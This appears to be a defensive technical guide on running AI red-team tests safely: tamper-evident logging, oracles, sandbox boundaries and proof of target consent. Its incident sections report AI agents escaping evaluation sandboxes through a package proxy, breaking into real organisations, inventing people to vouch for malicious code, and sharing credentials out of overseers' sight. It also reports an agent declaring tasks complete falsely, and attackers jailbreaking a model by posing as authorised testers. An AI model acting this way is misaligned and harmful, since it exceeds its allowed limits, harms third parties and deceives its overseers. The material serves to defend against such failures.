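Only someone who knows that the last digest was e604 can tell the difference. The recorder should therefore regularly send the latest digest to a place that the operator doesn't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator alone keeps the log, others still have to trust the operator. It lists timestamping services, public append-only logs and blockchains as places to publish digests. For the refund test, an email to the outside auditor would be enough. An outside copy also shows when entries have been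 removed from the end of the log, which is otherwise hard to detect because the shorter chain is still consistent.

A published digest protects only the entries made before it. If the recorder sends a digest every 50 attempts, an intruder could rewrite up to 50 attempts without detection. The operator should also publish a digest of the scope and the oracle's rule before the test begins, so that nobody can change the definition of success to suit the results.

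Logs can also be digitally signed. A signature lets outsiders check who produced a log, but anyone who steals the recorder's key can sign a forged one. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks log protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) limits the damage from such a theft by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine uses a one-way function to derive the next key, then erases the old one. An intruder who captures the machine finds only the current key and can't derive earlier keys to read or forge past entries. Kelsey later cautioned, in a remark preserved in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that the method works only if the machine is trustworthy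 when it writes the entries.

### What an intact log can leave out

A log that nobody has altered can still lack the most important event. Ying and colleagues state that their system's checks "cannot reveal an event that lies outside an instrumented boundary". If a message reaches the refund agent through the public contact form and the recorder watches only the gateway, the log will have no entry for that message, even without tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that combines signatures with a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for the same reason.

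Numbering the entries lets an auditor detect some of the missing ones. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among AI agents, entries are numbered separately for each monitored channel. If the gateway's deliveries skip from 212 to 214, the auditor knows that one is missing. The message sent through the contact form never received a number, so its absence leaves no gap in the count.

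Finding that message requires a second record from a different source. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the two records in both directions. Each delivery in the recorder's log should match a message in the staging shop's conversation history, and each message should match a delivery. A message without a delivery means something reached the agent without passing through the gateway. The operator can compare the payment ledger with the logged tool calls in the same way. These comparisons work only if the agent doesn't write the second record, and they miss any event that appears in neither record.

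### An oracle outside both agents

The oracle needs access that the generator doesn't have. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system with two agents and a separate verifier. The analyser reads the tested agent's source code and notes possible weaknesses. The exploiter turns these notes into attacks, runs them and revises those that fail. The verifier is an ordinary program that checks for a specific result, such as a changed database record or an outgoing request.

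| Access | Analyser | Exploiter | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send attacks to the target | No | Yes | No |
| Read the target's protected state | No | No | Where needed |
| Decide whether an attack succeeded | No | No | Yes |

This separates attacking from judging, but the exploiter both invents its attacks and sends them from its own container to an isolated copy of the target. In the design described here, the exploiter would count as part of the generator and would have to submit its attacks to the gateway. The verifier could stay as it is.

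Liang and colleagues tested the system on 72 known weaknesses in 12 open-source agent projects. It succeeded on 59.3 percent, averaged over three runs, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded on 38.4 percent with its default budget. In 92 of its 216 runs, Codex declared the task complete although the verifier had confirmed no success. Counting those runs as successes would have raised its rate to 81 percent.

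Someone also has to check the oracle. Liang and colleagues included a weakness in their benchmark only after running a known attack and confirming that the verifier could recognise the result. In the refund test, an administrator can do a similar check by issuing refunds of 150 and 350 euros on the staging copy before the generator starts. The oracle should report only the larger one. Without this check, an oracle connected to the wrong ledger would find no violations in 500 attempts, and the shop would conclude that every attack had failed.

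The oracle also has to link each effect to an attempt. Liang and colleagues credited a successful attack only if it matched a weakness the analyser had reported in the same project, so the system couldn't report a hard weakness and exploit an easier one. In the refund test, the oracle should match each refund to the conversation that led to it. Otherwise a delayed payment from attempt 40 could count as a success for attempt 41.

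Even a correct oracle detects only the violations its designer anticipated. AgentXploit found eight further weaknesses that its benchmark didn't score. An oracle that adds up refunds will miss an agent that gives away store credit or reveals another customer's address. Each GreyZone scenario defines its own violation and oracle, and an operator could similarly run several oracles on the same log.

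Ordinary code may read structured evidence better than a language model does. Ying and colleagues' code got every required part of the diagnosis right in 85.8 percent of 120 cases labelled by people, compared with 68.3 percent for a language-model judge with the same data. The scenarios were artificial, and code that suits five agent platforms may need changes for others. But anyone with the same log can rerun the code and get the same answer.

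### Evidence that the target can influence

An attacker can still fool an oracle that uses ordinary code by controlling what it reads. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, examined a testing tool with 15 automatic checks that label a finding as confirmed. They triggered nine of them without the weakness being present, and all nine relied on data the attacker could write. The other six relied on something outside the attacker's control, such as a secret value chosen by the tester or a separate look at what the server had stored.

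Fujiyama and Shamim then used this distinction to predict, before attempting any attack, which of 16 other checks they could forge. Under their original assumptions, 13 of the predictions were right. All 16 were right after they gave the attacker an additional ability in response to a wrong prediction.

They also report 99.9 percent accuracy on checks from public scanning tools. Their abstract gives the number of checks as 12,203, but the accuracy applies to the 10,925 they could score. They left out 121 checks that reported a weakness even on harmless input, 1,102 that gave the attacker nothing to write to, and 55 that they couldn't evaluate. Of the scored checks, they forged 10,325 and failed to forge 15, while 585 were out of the attacker's reach by definition. Excluding those 585 gives a more informative figure of 10,325 out of 10,340, which is also 99.9 percent. They analysed the checks'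 specifications and didn't run the checks against live systems.

Language models were harder to fool than the tool's fixed rule. The rule failed once the attacker controlled about 2 percent of the response, while the models typically failed at about 50 percent. The eight models tested were small and openly available, so larger ones might do better. Combining a rule with a panel of models made the results worse, because the combination accepted a finding if either the rule or the panel did. It was wrong on 99 percent of the attacked evidence.

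False confirmations fell from 97 percent to zero over 1,932 attacked cases when the decision relied on evidence outside the attacker's control or required two separate signs of a weakness. The 1,932 cases are probably variations on the same findings, since that is exactly 12 times the 161 findings available for attack. The stricter policy also confirmed only seven (18 percent) of 39 findings that the tool had originally accepted. The tool's own checks had labelled those 39, so some may not have been real.

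Fujiyama and Shamim recovered the other 32 by adding a third verdict that passes doubtful cases to a person. With this change, the system confirmed no forged findings automatically and lost none of the 39. The 32 findings came from evidence that nobody had attacked, so people would have extra work even without an attack, although Fujiyama and Shamim suggest they would have it only during one.

These protections failed when the scanned system was hostile, as the target in an agent test may be. The refund test avoids this problem if the operator runs the emulated payment service and the oracle reads that service's ledger directly. The refund agent can then add 350 euros to the ledger only by making the payment, which is the violation. The agent's reply to the customer is much weaker evidence, because both the agent and the generator can influence the wording.

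Misleading evidence can also hide a real weakness. *ATOBench* ran 450 tests in 225 matched pairs with five models, all attacking the same deliberately vulnerable online shop. In one test of each pair, a program between the agent and the shop altered selected responses after the shop had processed the request. The weakness and at least one way to find valid evidence of it remained. An agent received credit only if it obtained valid evidence and its report made a claim the evidence supported.

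| Weakness | Success with true responses | Success with altered responses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another customer's basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Sensitive data in a login token | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Database flaw | 44.0% | 0.0% |

With the database flaw, the typical altered run had 14 more actions than its partner, nine of them repeats. The agent tried a different approach in 19 of the 75 altered runs, but none of these runs recovered the evidence. The comparison between weaknesses isn't quite even, because the program altered every matching response for the database flaw, at most two for the basket and only one for the token. It still shows that a long log is weak evidence that a test was thorough.

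An operator who runs both the test and the staging shop can give the oracle a source that the generator does not receive, such as the shop's ledger. The ledger can then show that attempt 41 worked, even if the generator was misled and classified it as a failure.

### Three possible outcomes

An oracle that can answer only yes or no has to guess when evidence is missing. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim about an agent, depending on whether the records support it, contradict it or leave it undecidable. A single attack attempt can have three outcomes as well:

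- **Violation:** the evidence links the attempt to an effect that the rule forbids. In the refund test, this means refunds totalling more than 200 euros, or a tool call that tried to pay that much.
- **No violation:** the message arrived, the agent finished its work, and the complete records for the attempt show no forbidden effect.
- **Insufficient evidence:** the records support neither of the other outcomes. The oracle names the missing record.

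A finding of no violation needs more evidence than a finding of a violation, because it depends on records of everything the agent might have done. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email with an attachment. One email went out without an approval in the authorisation server's log. If that log is complete, this one email is enough to refute the claim for the whole month. For another email, the log for the relevant hour is missing, so nobody can tell whether anyone approved it. To support the claim, the firm would need a record for every email.

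A single confirmed refund of 350 euros proves that the agent can break the limit, even if half the log is missing. The oracle can report no violation only if it has the complete ledger and has waited long enough for delayed payments to appear. If the gateway recorded a message's delivery as unknown, that message is classified as insufficient evidence unless a later check establishes what happened. A proposal that the gateway refused doesn't count as an attempt, because it never tested the agent.

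### Counting attempts without evidence

Suppose 20 of the 500 attempts end in a violation, 380 end without one, and 100 lack evidence because the payment service's log failed for part of the test. The success rate depends on how the operator treats those 100.

| Treatment of the 100 attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed attacks | 20 / 500 | 4% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 400 | 5% |
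| Allow for every possibility | 20 / 500 to 120 / 500 | 4% to 24% |

The 4 percent figure is the lowest rate consistent with the evidence, and reporting it alone means counting attempts with missing records as successful defences. The 5 percent figure rests on the assumption that attacks succeeded equally often in the attempts with and without evidence. That could be reasonable if the log failed at random, but it would be wrong if records of successful attacks were more likely to be lost, for example because a large refund crashed the payment emulator.

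The range from 4 to 24 percent requires no such assumption. For *n* attempts, with *v* violations and *m* attempts without evidence, the range is *v*/*n* to (*v* + *m*)/*n*. *ATOBench* reports such ranges. Among pairs in which the agent found the basket weakness with true responses and then received an altered response, 13 of the 21 runs with a known outcome succeeded again, or 61.9 percent. Including the runs with unknown outcomes gives a range of 50.0 to 69.2 percent, which corresponds to five such runs.

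Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If the shop will launch the agent only when no attack succeeds, the 20 violations rule out a launch, whatever the missing outcomes were. If it accepts a rate below 10 percent, the test is inconclusive. If a test recorded no violations but was missing 100 outcomes, the rate could still be as high as 20 percent, and readers couldn't tell that from a report of "no successful attacks."

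The operator can narrow the range by recovering evidence, for instance from a backup of the ledger. Repeating the 100 messages is less useful because the agent may respond differently the second time, so the new runs are further attempts and don't show what happened in the original ones. The range reflects only the uncertainty from missing evidence. It doesn't account for chance variation, and it doesn't estimate how often real customers would succeed, since they don't revise their messages as persistently as the generator does.

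### Who may read the log

A complete log contains working attacks, including the exact wording of the 20 messages that got past the refund limit and proof that they worked. It may also contain secrets that the agent revealed. Liang and colleagues left reusable attack text out of their publication. Their system also found that GPT Academic, an open-source research assistant, stored conversations, including access keys, in unencrypted logs.

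An auditor needs the exact bytes to check what the agent received, so removing the sensitive parts would make the log safer but less useful. The recorder can instead encrypt the attack text, store it separately, and keep only its digest in the chained log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and can disclose individual events. If the operator later deletes the attack text, the chain remains valid because it never contained that text. The recorder should add a random value to the text before computing the digest, and store that value with the text. Otherwise someone could find a short secret, such as a four-digit code, by trying guesses until one produced the same digest.

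Different readers need different parts of the log:

| Reader | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Generator | The agent's reply and the verdict for its own attempts |
| Oracle | The tool calls and the state before and after |
| Developers of the refund agent | The full text of attacks that led to violations |
| Auditor | All decisions and digests, and the full text of selected attempts |
| Management or the public | Rates, ranges and a description of the weakness |

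The people who administer the recorder don't need to be able to read the attacks. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites NIST security controls that call for dividing duties among people and protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. The operator can encrypt the attack log, give the decryption key to someone other than the administrator, and record every use of the key. This deters casual copying, but an authorised reader can still take the attacks elsewhere.

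The log is full of text written to manipulate a language model, so an operator who asks an ordinary AI assistant to summarise it exposes that assistant to every attack in the test. The summarising model should have no tools or credentials, and the official results should come from the oracle's verdicts.

Some parts of the log should also be kept longer than others. Once the developers have fixed a weakness and confirmed the fix, the attack text is mostly a liability. Versions, network settings, decisions and digests should be kept much longer, because faults in test systems can be discovered long after the test. SC Media warns that by then the logs may have expired, and nobody may know which tests used the faulty configuration.

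## Testing the boundary before relying on it

The operator should look for configuration faults before the first attack. If one is found after a test, the operator can only work out which results to discard, and a fault in the boundary around the generator may also have harmed people not involved in the test. Three incidents in 2026 show how experienced testers came to rely on boundaries that didn't hold, or that no longer suited the models inside them.

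### Three boundaries that failed in 2026

In each case, testers were measuring how well AI models can hack. The models had to break into practice targets, and they ran without the usual filters against hacking so that testers could see the models' full ability.

OpenAI's containers had no direct internet connection. Agents that needed a software package got it through a proxy inside OpenAI's network, which fetched packages from outside. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes how agents exploited a previously unknown weakness in this proxy in July and reached the public internet through it. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for solutions to their test tasks. The network rules had blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly, but the agent got out through the proxy, which the rules permitted on the assumption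 that it would only fetch packages.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, meant to keep its environments off the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, and nobody had noticed the open connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, models had broken into real organisations, three in total. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

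Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. An operator who finds a similar fault should check every test that used the same infrastructure.

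The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the 19 actions, adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

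### What the separation would have changed

In all three incidents, the model that invented the attacks also carried them out, and no gateway checked each attack against a scope. The incidents therefore can't show whether the full separated design works, but we can work out which steps it would have blocked.

In a test like the online shop's, a properly confined generator could not take any of these routes because it has no terminal, package proxy or internet connection.

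The benefit is smaller when a test needs a terminal. OpenAI had given many containers the same login for the package proxy, and in June agents used it to gain administrator rights. A credential broker would have kept that login out of the containers. But OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and agents still got out on 8 July through a different weakness. Once outside, they used credentials that other people had accidentally published, which no broker could have withheld. A proxy that fetches packages for a worker is part of the trusted computing base and needs as much scrutiny as the gateway.

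In Irregular's environment, a gateway with a list of permitted addresses would have blocked requests sent through it to the real companies. But the operator would still have had to find and close the machines' own connection to the internet.

Under this design, AISI would have had to write down which outside services the agents could use and for what. A rule that allowed downloads but no accounts, messages or uploads would have blocked the most serious actions that AISI describes. If AISI had listed the whole internet as in scope, the gateway would have let those actions through.

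### The acceptance procedure

The operator runs the checks below from inside the generator's compartment, using an ordinary program in place of the generator. Evidence for a pass should come from outside the compartment wherever possible, because a request that returns an error inside may still have reached its destination. Each check also needs a counterpart that succeeds, since a broken test program would otherwise pass every check.

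| Check | What the operator tries | Evidence that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | Contact the target, a neighbouring machine and a listening server that the operator runs on the internet | None of them received anything, the firewall logged every refusal, and the same program works from an ordinary machine |
| Undeclared name lookups | Look up a new name in a domain that the operator owns | The domain's name server received no query, and a declared name still works |
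| Credential reads | Search files, settings and responses for the exact test credentials | No match, while a request through the gateway still logs in |
| Policy changes | Edit the scope, and submit a proposal that claims a wider one | The scope's digest is unchanged, and the gateway refuses the next out-of-scope proposal |
| Log writes | Add, alter and delete an entry | The log matches the digest stored outside, and its only new entries are the recorder's own |
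| Fictional names | Look up every name in the test from inside and outside | Inside, only the staging address; outside, no result or a domain that the operator owns |
| Decoy credentials | Use each decoy once | An alarm reaches the person on duty and identifies the decoy |
| Stop control | Raise an alarm during a rehearsal | After the time limit, no deliveries, new credentials or running workers, and a complete log |

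The operator should repeat the connection and lookup checks from the worker and from the target's environment, since both run software that an attack may take over.

Two boundaries can block the same connection but differ greatly in how hard they are to bypass. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a commentary by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for rating a sandbox's controls. At level 1, a program can ignore the control, as with a proxy setting that works only if programs follow it. At level 3, the operating system's kernel enforces the control, and nobody can reverse it once it is in force. A test program that followed the proxy setting would get the same result at both levels, so the operator's program has to ignore such settings.

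Connections the operator deliberately left open need a separate check, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one. The operator asks each permitted service to contact the outside listening server. The check passes if the server receives nothing and the service still does its normal job.

It also helps if the test environment can reach few outside services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the environment's only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.

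Irregular checked whether its fictional company name was free but missed a little-known domain. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. An operator can avoid this problem by registering the name or using an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

The operator should also look up the target's name while the simulated target is switched off. In four of the runs in Anthropic's review, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, then found and attacked the real company with the same name. If the internal name server forwards unanswered lookups to the public internet, an outage of the staging shop could send the next request to a real site outside the test. Unique names don't remove the need for a closed boundary, because one model in Irregular's tests moved on to a site whose name was only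 similar to the target's.

A decoy credential grants no access and triggers an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The operator puts a different decoy in each place the generator should never see, such as the broker's storage and the recorder's machine, so an alarm also shows which place leaked. These decoys are separate from the dummy secrets in the staging shop.

During the test, any alarm from a decoy ends the run. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because an intruder may take something other than the decoy. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes voluntary guidance from three US agencies, issued in October 2026, that suggests similar decoys for detecting agents that have gained access outside their bounds.

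On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation and the package proxy, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

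A rehearsal should test the decision to stop as well as the stop button. The operator sets off an alarm without warning the person on duty and measures the time from the alarm to the last delivery. In a second rehearsal, nobody answers the alarm, and the run should end by itself.

The time limit depends on how quickly the attacks go out. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. If the shop's gateway delivers two messages a minute, it can deliver 120 more in an hour, almost a quarter of the budget.

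### Letting the generator look for a way out

Fixed checks cover only the routes the operator has thought of. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally the exercise runs inside a second sandbox.

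In the separated design, the generator would make this attempt. The check passes if the outer sandbox records no unauthorised traffic over an agreed amount of effort.

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's figures support this. Its agents had used the package proxy to leave notes for one another. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in the notes were among those 198.

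The shop can't guarantee that a successful attack exists, since the test is meant to find out whether the refund agent has a weakness. But it can plant a weakness in a second copy of the agent and confirm that the generator finds it. It should also expect the most attempts to cross the boundary when the refund agent is hardest to fool.

The wording of the generator's instructions can reduce that pressure. Anthropic recommends telling a model that it should not use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. In the Irregular tests, that false claim gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But instructions and hints cannot replace a barrier. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, its model Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

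### When to repeat the checks

OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. The operator should therefore repeat the procedure after any change to the network, software, credentials, scope or model. The model is included because a boundary that was adequate for the old one may not contain the new one.

Some checks have to come before every run, because a stranger can register a domain without the operator changing anything, and a connection can open by mistake. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so people will eventually stop doing a check that needs an hour of somebody's attention each time. A program can do most of the checks in the table. The escape attempt and the stop rehearsal take longer, and the operator can save them for new models and larger changes.

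The operator can make the procedure hard to skip by storing the results with a digest of the configuration. The gateway then does not start if the current configuration has a different digest or the results are too old.

The boundary should also be tested before evaluations restart after an incident. The US guidance recommends first confirming that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted destinations and shutdown controls work. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of the package proxy. It rebuilt the proxy and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet early the next day.

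### What a clean result proves

Suppose the operator makes *n* independent probes, each with the same chance *p* of getting through the boundary. The probability that none gets through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 probes, the bound is 0.99 percent, and dividing 3 by the number of probes gives nearly the same answer, 1 percent. If more than 1 percent of such probes could get through, the operator would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one succeed.

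The result applies only to probes chosen the same way as those 300. Repeating one blocked connection 300 times tests only one rule.

An adversary also chooses its attempts differently from an operator. If there are 10,000 possible routes out of the compartment and one is open, an operator who tries 300 at random has a 97 percent chance of finding nothing, and would be right to conclude that fewer than 1 percent are open. A generator that works through all the routes without repeating any is certain to find the open one, after about 5,000 attempts on average, or fewer if it can guess where operators tend to make mistakes. The boundary fails against such a generator if even one route is open, however low the average failure rate.

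National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the US guidance tells operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

Attempts are also not independent if agents can learn from one another. OpenAI's agents used their message board to share credentials and methods with agents in separate runs. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts left behind by an earlier one. One success can therefore lead to many more, which is a reason to wipe everything shared between runs.

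A few failed attempts to get past a boundary do little to prove that it holds. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt proxy failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached an outside website. Even if the attempts had been independent, three failures would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 63 percent.

Test runs can also miss rare behaviour. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, an operator would have a 97 percent chance of seeing 300 clean runs, and would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper confidence bound on the rate down to 1 in 10,000. But the internet connection was open whether or not a model used it, so one direct check could have found it. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet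 path beforehand would have helped.

When an adversary is searching for a way through, confidence in the boundary has to come mainly from how it is built. The operator can permit fewer services and use more than one barrier, as OpenAI now recommends. If two independent barriers each let through 1 percent of probes, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. However, barriers that share an administrator login or a configuration file can fail together.

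A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning isn't fully independent of the model. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A firewall log would have shown the outside connections regardless of the model's reasoning.

### How much realism a test needs

An isolated test can make a target look safer, or an attacker look weaker, than it is. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. AISI left its connection open for the same reason. Since the incident, AISI has required a specific justification for internet access and has been building finer controls into its hacking tests. Anthropic allows no access by default and considers exceptions based on whether testers can reliably detect and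 halt a run that leaves its scope.

Often a test needs only a small part of the internet, such as the tools that AISI's agents were meant to download. An operator could put these in a package store beforehand and give the store no outside connection, so that it couldn't send requests to the internet even if it were compromised. The agents couldn't then download a tool the operator hadn't foreseen, which may matter when measuring a model's full hacking ability. This restriction wouldn't affect the shop, because its customers can only send messages.

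Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to increase realism in steps. Tests would start in simulated networks and move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would use external systems only in exceptional cases, with explicit lists of destinations and human approval. For the refund agent, the stages could look like this:

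| Stage | What the agent is connected to | What the stage adds | Condition for starting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated services | Imitations of the shop, payment service and email | Whether persuasion works at all | The acceptance checks pass |
| Private copy of the real software | The staging shop, with invented customers and a local mail receiver | Faults in the actual application | The oracle detects a planted weakness, and the stop rehearsal meets its time limit |
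| Named outside test services | The payment company's own test system, through the gateway | Whether the payment company would reject a suspicious refund | The payment company agrees in writing, and the gateway blocks every other destination |
| Authorised live systems | The live shop, with one account that the operator owns | Whether a weakness also exists in the live configuration | Every affected owner agrees, and a person approves each delivery |

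Most tests can stop at the private copy. Later stages are for specific questions the earlier ones couldn't answer. People who haven't agreed to take part, like the software maintainers in AISI's incident, shouldn't be involved at any stage.

The live stage doesn't need the generator. A person can choose a few recorded messages that worked on the staging copy and have the gateway send them to the live shop from a new, narrowly limited test account. A successful replay confirms the weakness without letting the generator try anything new on a system that holds real customers' money, but a failed one is weak evidence that the live shop is safe, because the live agent may answer differently.

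## Judging how far the separation prevents misuse

Even if the boundary passes every check, some people on the trusted side may want to attack a system without its owner's consent, and the gateway delivers any attack that the scope allows. The table applies six kinds of misuse to the refund test.

| Misuse | What the separation stops | What it only records | What it leaves untouched | Further control |
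|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator names a rival's shop as the target | Nothing, once the rival is in the scope | The scope and every attack | The attacks on the rival | Proof that the rival agreed |
| An insider adds the live shop to the scope | Actions for which the broker has no login | The change and who made it | Anyone with the right to edit the scope | A ceiling that the insider can't raise, and a second approver |
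| A customer reuses the attacks elsewhere | Reuse through the same gateway | Who opened the log | Messages sent from any other computer | Limits on export |
| A thief uses the operator's account | Copying the target's login, and attacks outside the scope | The thief's actions, under the operator's name | Tests within the scope, and old attacks in the log | Stronger logins and fast revocation |
| Permitted actions add up to harm | Any single step outside the scope | Every step | The combined effect | Limits on totals, and review across tests |
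| An intruder controls the gateway | Very little | Nothing reliable after the break-in | Everything that the broker's credentials permit | Limits and records that the gateway doesn't control |

### An operator who attacks someone else

The separation doesn't stop an operator from attacking a rival company's refund agent if that agent talks to anyone with a customer account. The operator can register an account, give the login to the broker and add the rival's address to the scope. Narrowing the credentials doesn't help, because an ordinary customer login is meant to allow conversations with the refund agent. The recorder logs the attack, but the operator keeps the log, so logging doesn't ensure that anyone else finds out.

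Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who posed as testers. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be from legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on their own.

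Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. A responsible penetration test has approval points at much the same stages, so human oversight of an operation doesn't show that the target's owner has agreed to it.

The pretext worked long enough for GTG-1002 to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity then triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Separating attack generation from execution would have given the group better records and a safer generator, but it wouldn't have protected any of the 30 organisations if the group had written the test's scope.

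### Why a claim can't establish permission

Suppose somebody tells a model or a gateway that the target's owner has approved a test. Bayes' rule gives the value of that statement as evidence:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | authorised) / P(claim | unauthorised)

If 95 percent of authorised testers make the claim and 90 percent of impostors do too, the fraction is about 1.06. The claim then raises the probability that a sender is authorised from 90 percent to only 90.5 percent. A better model might notice a clumsy story, but an impostor can copy a real tester's message word for word. The fraction is then exactly 1, and any program that sees only the message has to treat both senders alike.

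The message doesn't show what the target's owner has agreed to. The gateway can't determine this from the scope either, because an entry for a rival's shop has the same format as an entry for the operator's own.

In *aiAuthZ*, each user signs every message with a secret key, so a message that merely claims to come from the owner carries no authority. The signature establishes who sent the message, but not whether that person may attack a particular shop. *aiAuthZ* also excludes from its claims destructive actions that an authorised owner takes within their own rights.

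Useful evidence has to be something that an impostor would struggle to produce.

### Proof of control and written permission

One such proof is control of the target. A testing service can give the operator a random code and ask them to publish it in the target's domain records or on its server. Someone who only knows the web address of a rival's shop can't do this.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions, uses a similar check for cloud accounts. To show administrator rights, the applicant runs a command or creates a special role inside the account. The check covers the account from which the applicant will use Claude, not the systems the applicant will attack. A testing service could ask for the same demonstration in the target's account.

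Controlling a domain does not prove ownership, however, because an intruder can control it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Russian espionage group broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, then used stolen administrator logins to change domain records. Anyone with that access could also publish a verification code. The testing service should therefore contact the owner through a phone number or address it finds independently, and wait for a reply before starting the test.

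A test may also reach beyond what the owner's consent covers. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A test of such a provider, even with its permission, could expose the data of organisations that were never asked for consent.

Written authorisation can set these limits in advance. Noumi and colleagues require one that names the target before anyone uses any technique they discuss. For the refund test, the document would also list the permitted accounts and actions, the dates, and the person at the shop who can approve the test. The owner can sign it with a private key that the testing system never holds.

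The signature shows that the owner signed the document only if the public key is known to belong to the owner. If the operator supplies both the document and the "owner's" public key, the operator could have made both, and the gateway's check would still pass. The testing service should get the public key from the target's own domain or during the independent phone call.

Genuine permission doesn't guarantee good intent either. Some companies run bug bounty programmes, which invite anyone to look for weaknesses within published rules and pay for the ones they find. One suspected ShinyHunters criminal claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had infiltrated and extorted. If that is true, that person was validly invited to do some testing and went far beyond what was allowed. An authorisation therefore has to limit each test, regardless of the tester's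 reputation.

### Vetted access to offensive models

AI companies can restrict who gets access to models that will write serious attacks. Anthropic revised its access programme on 6 October 2026 and now offers three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers the testing of critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

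An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must document its company's security programme, name its leader and show evidence of its skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. A testing firm can instead qualify through an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a published software flaw. Applicants attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

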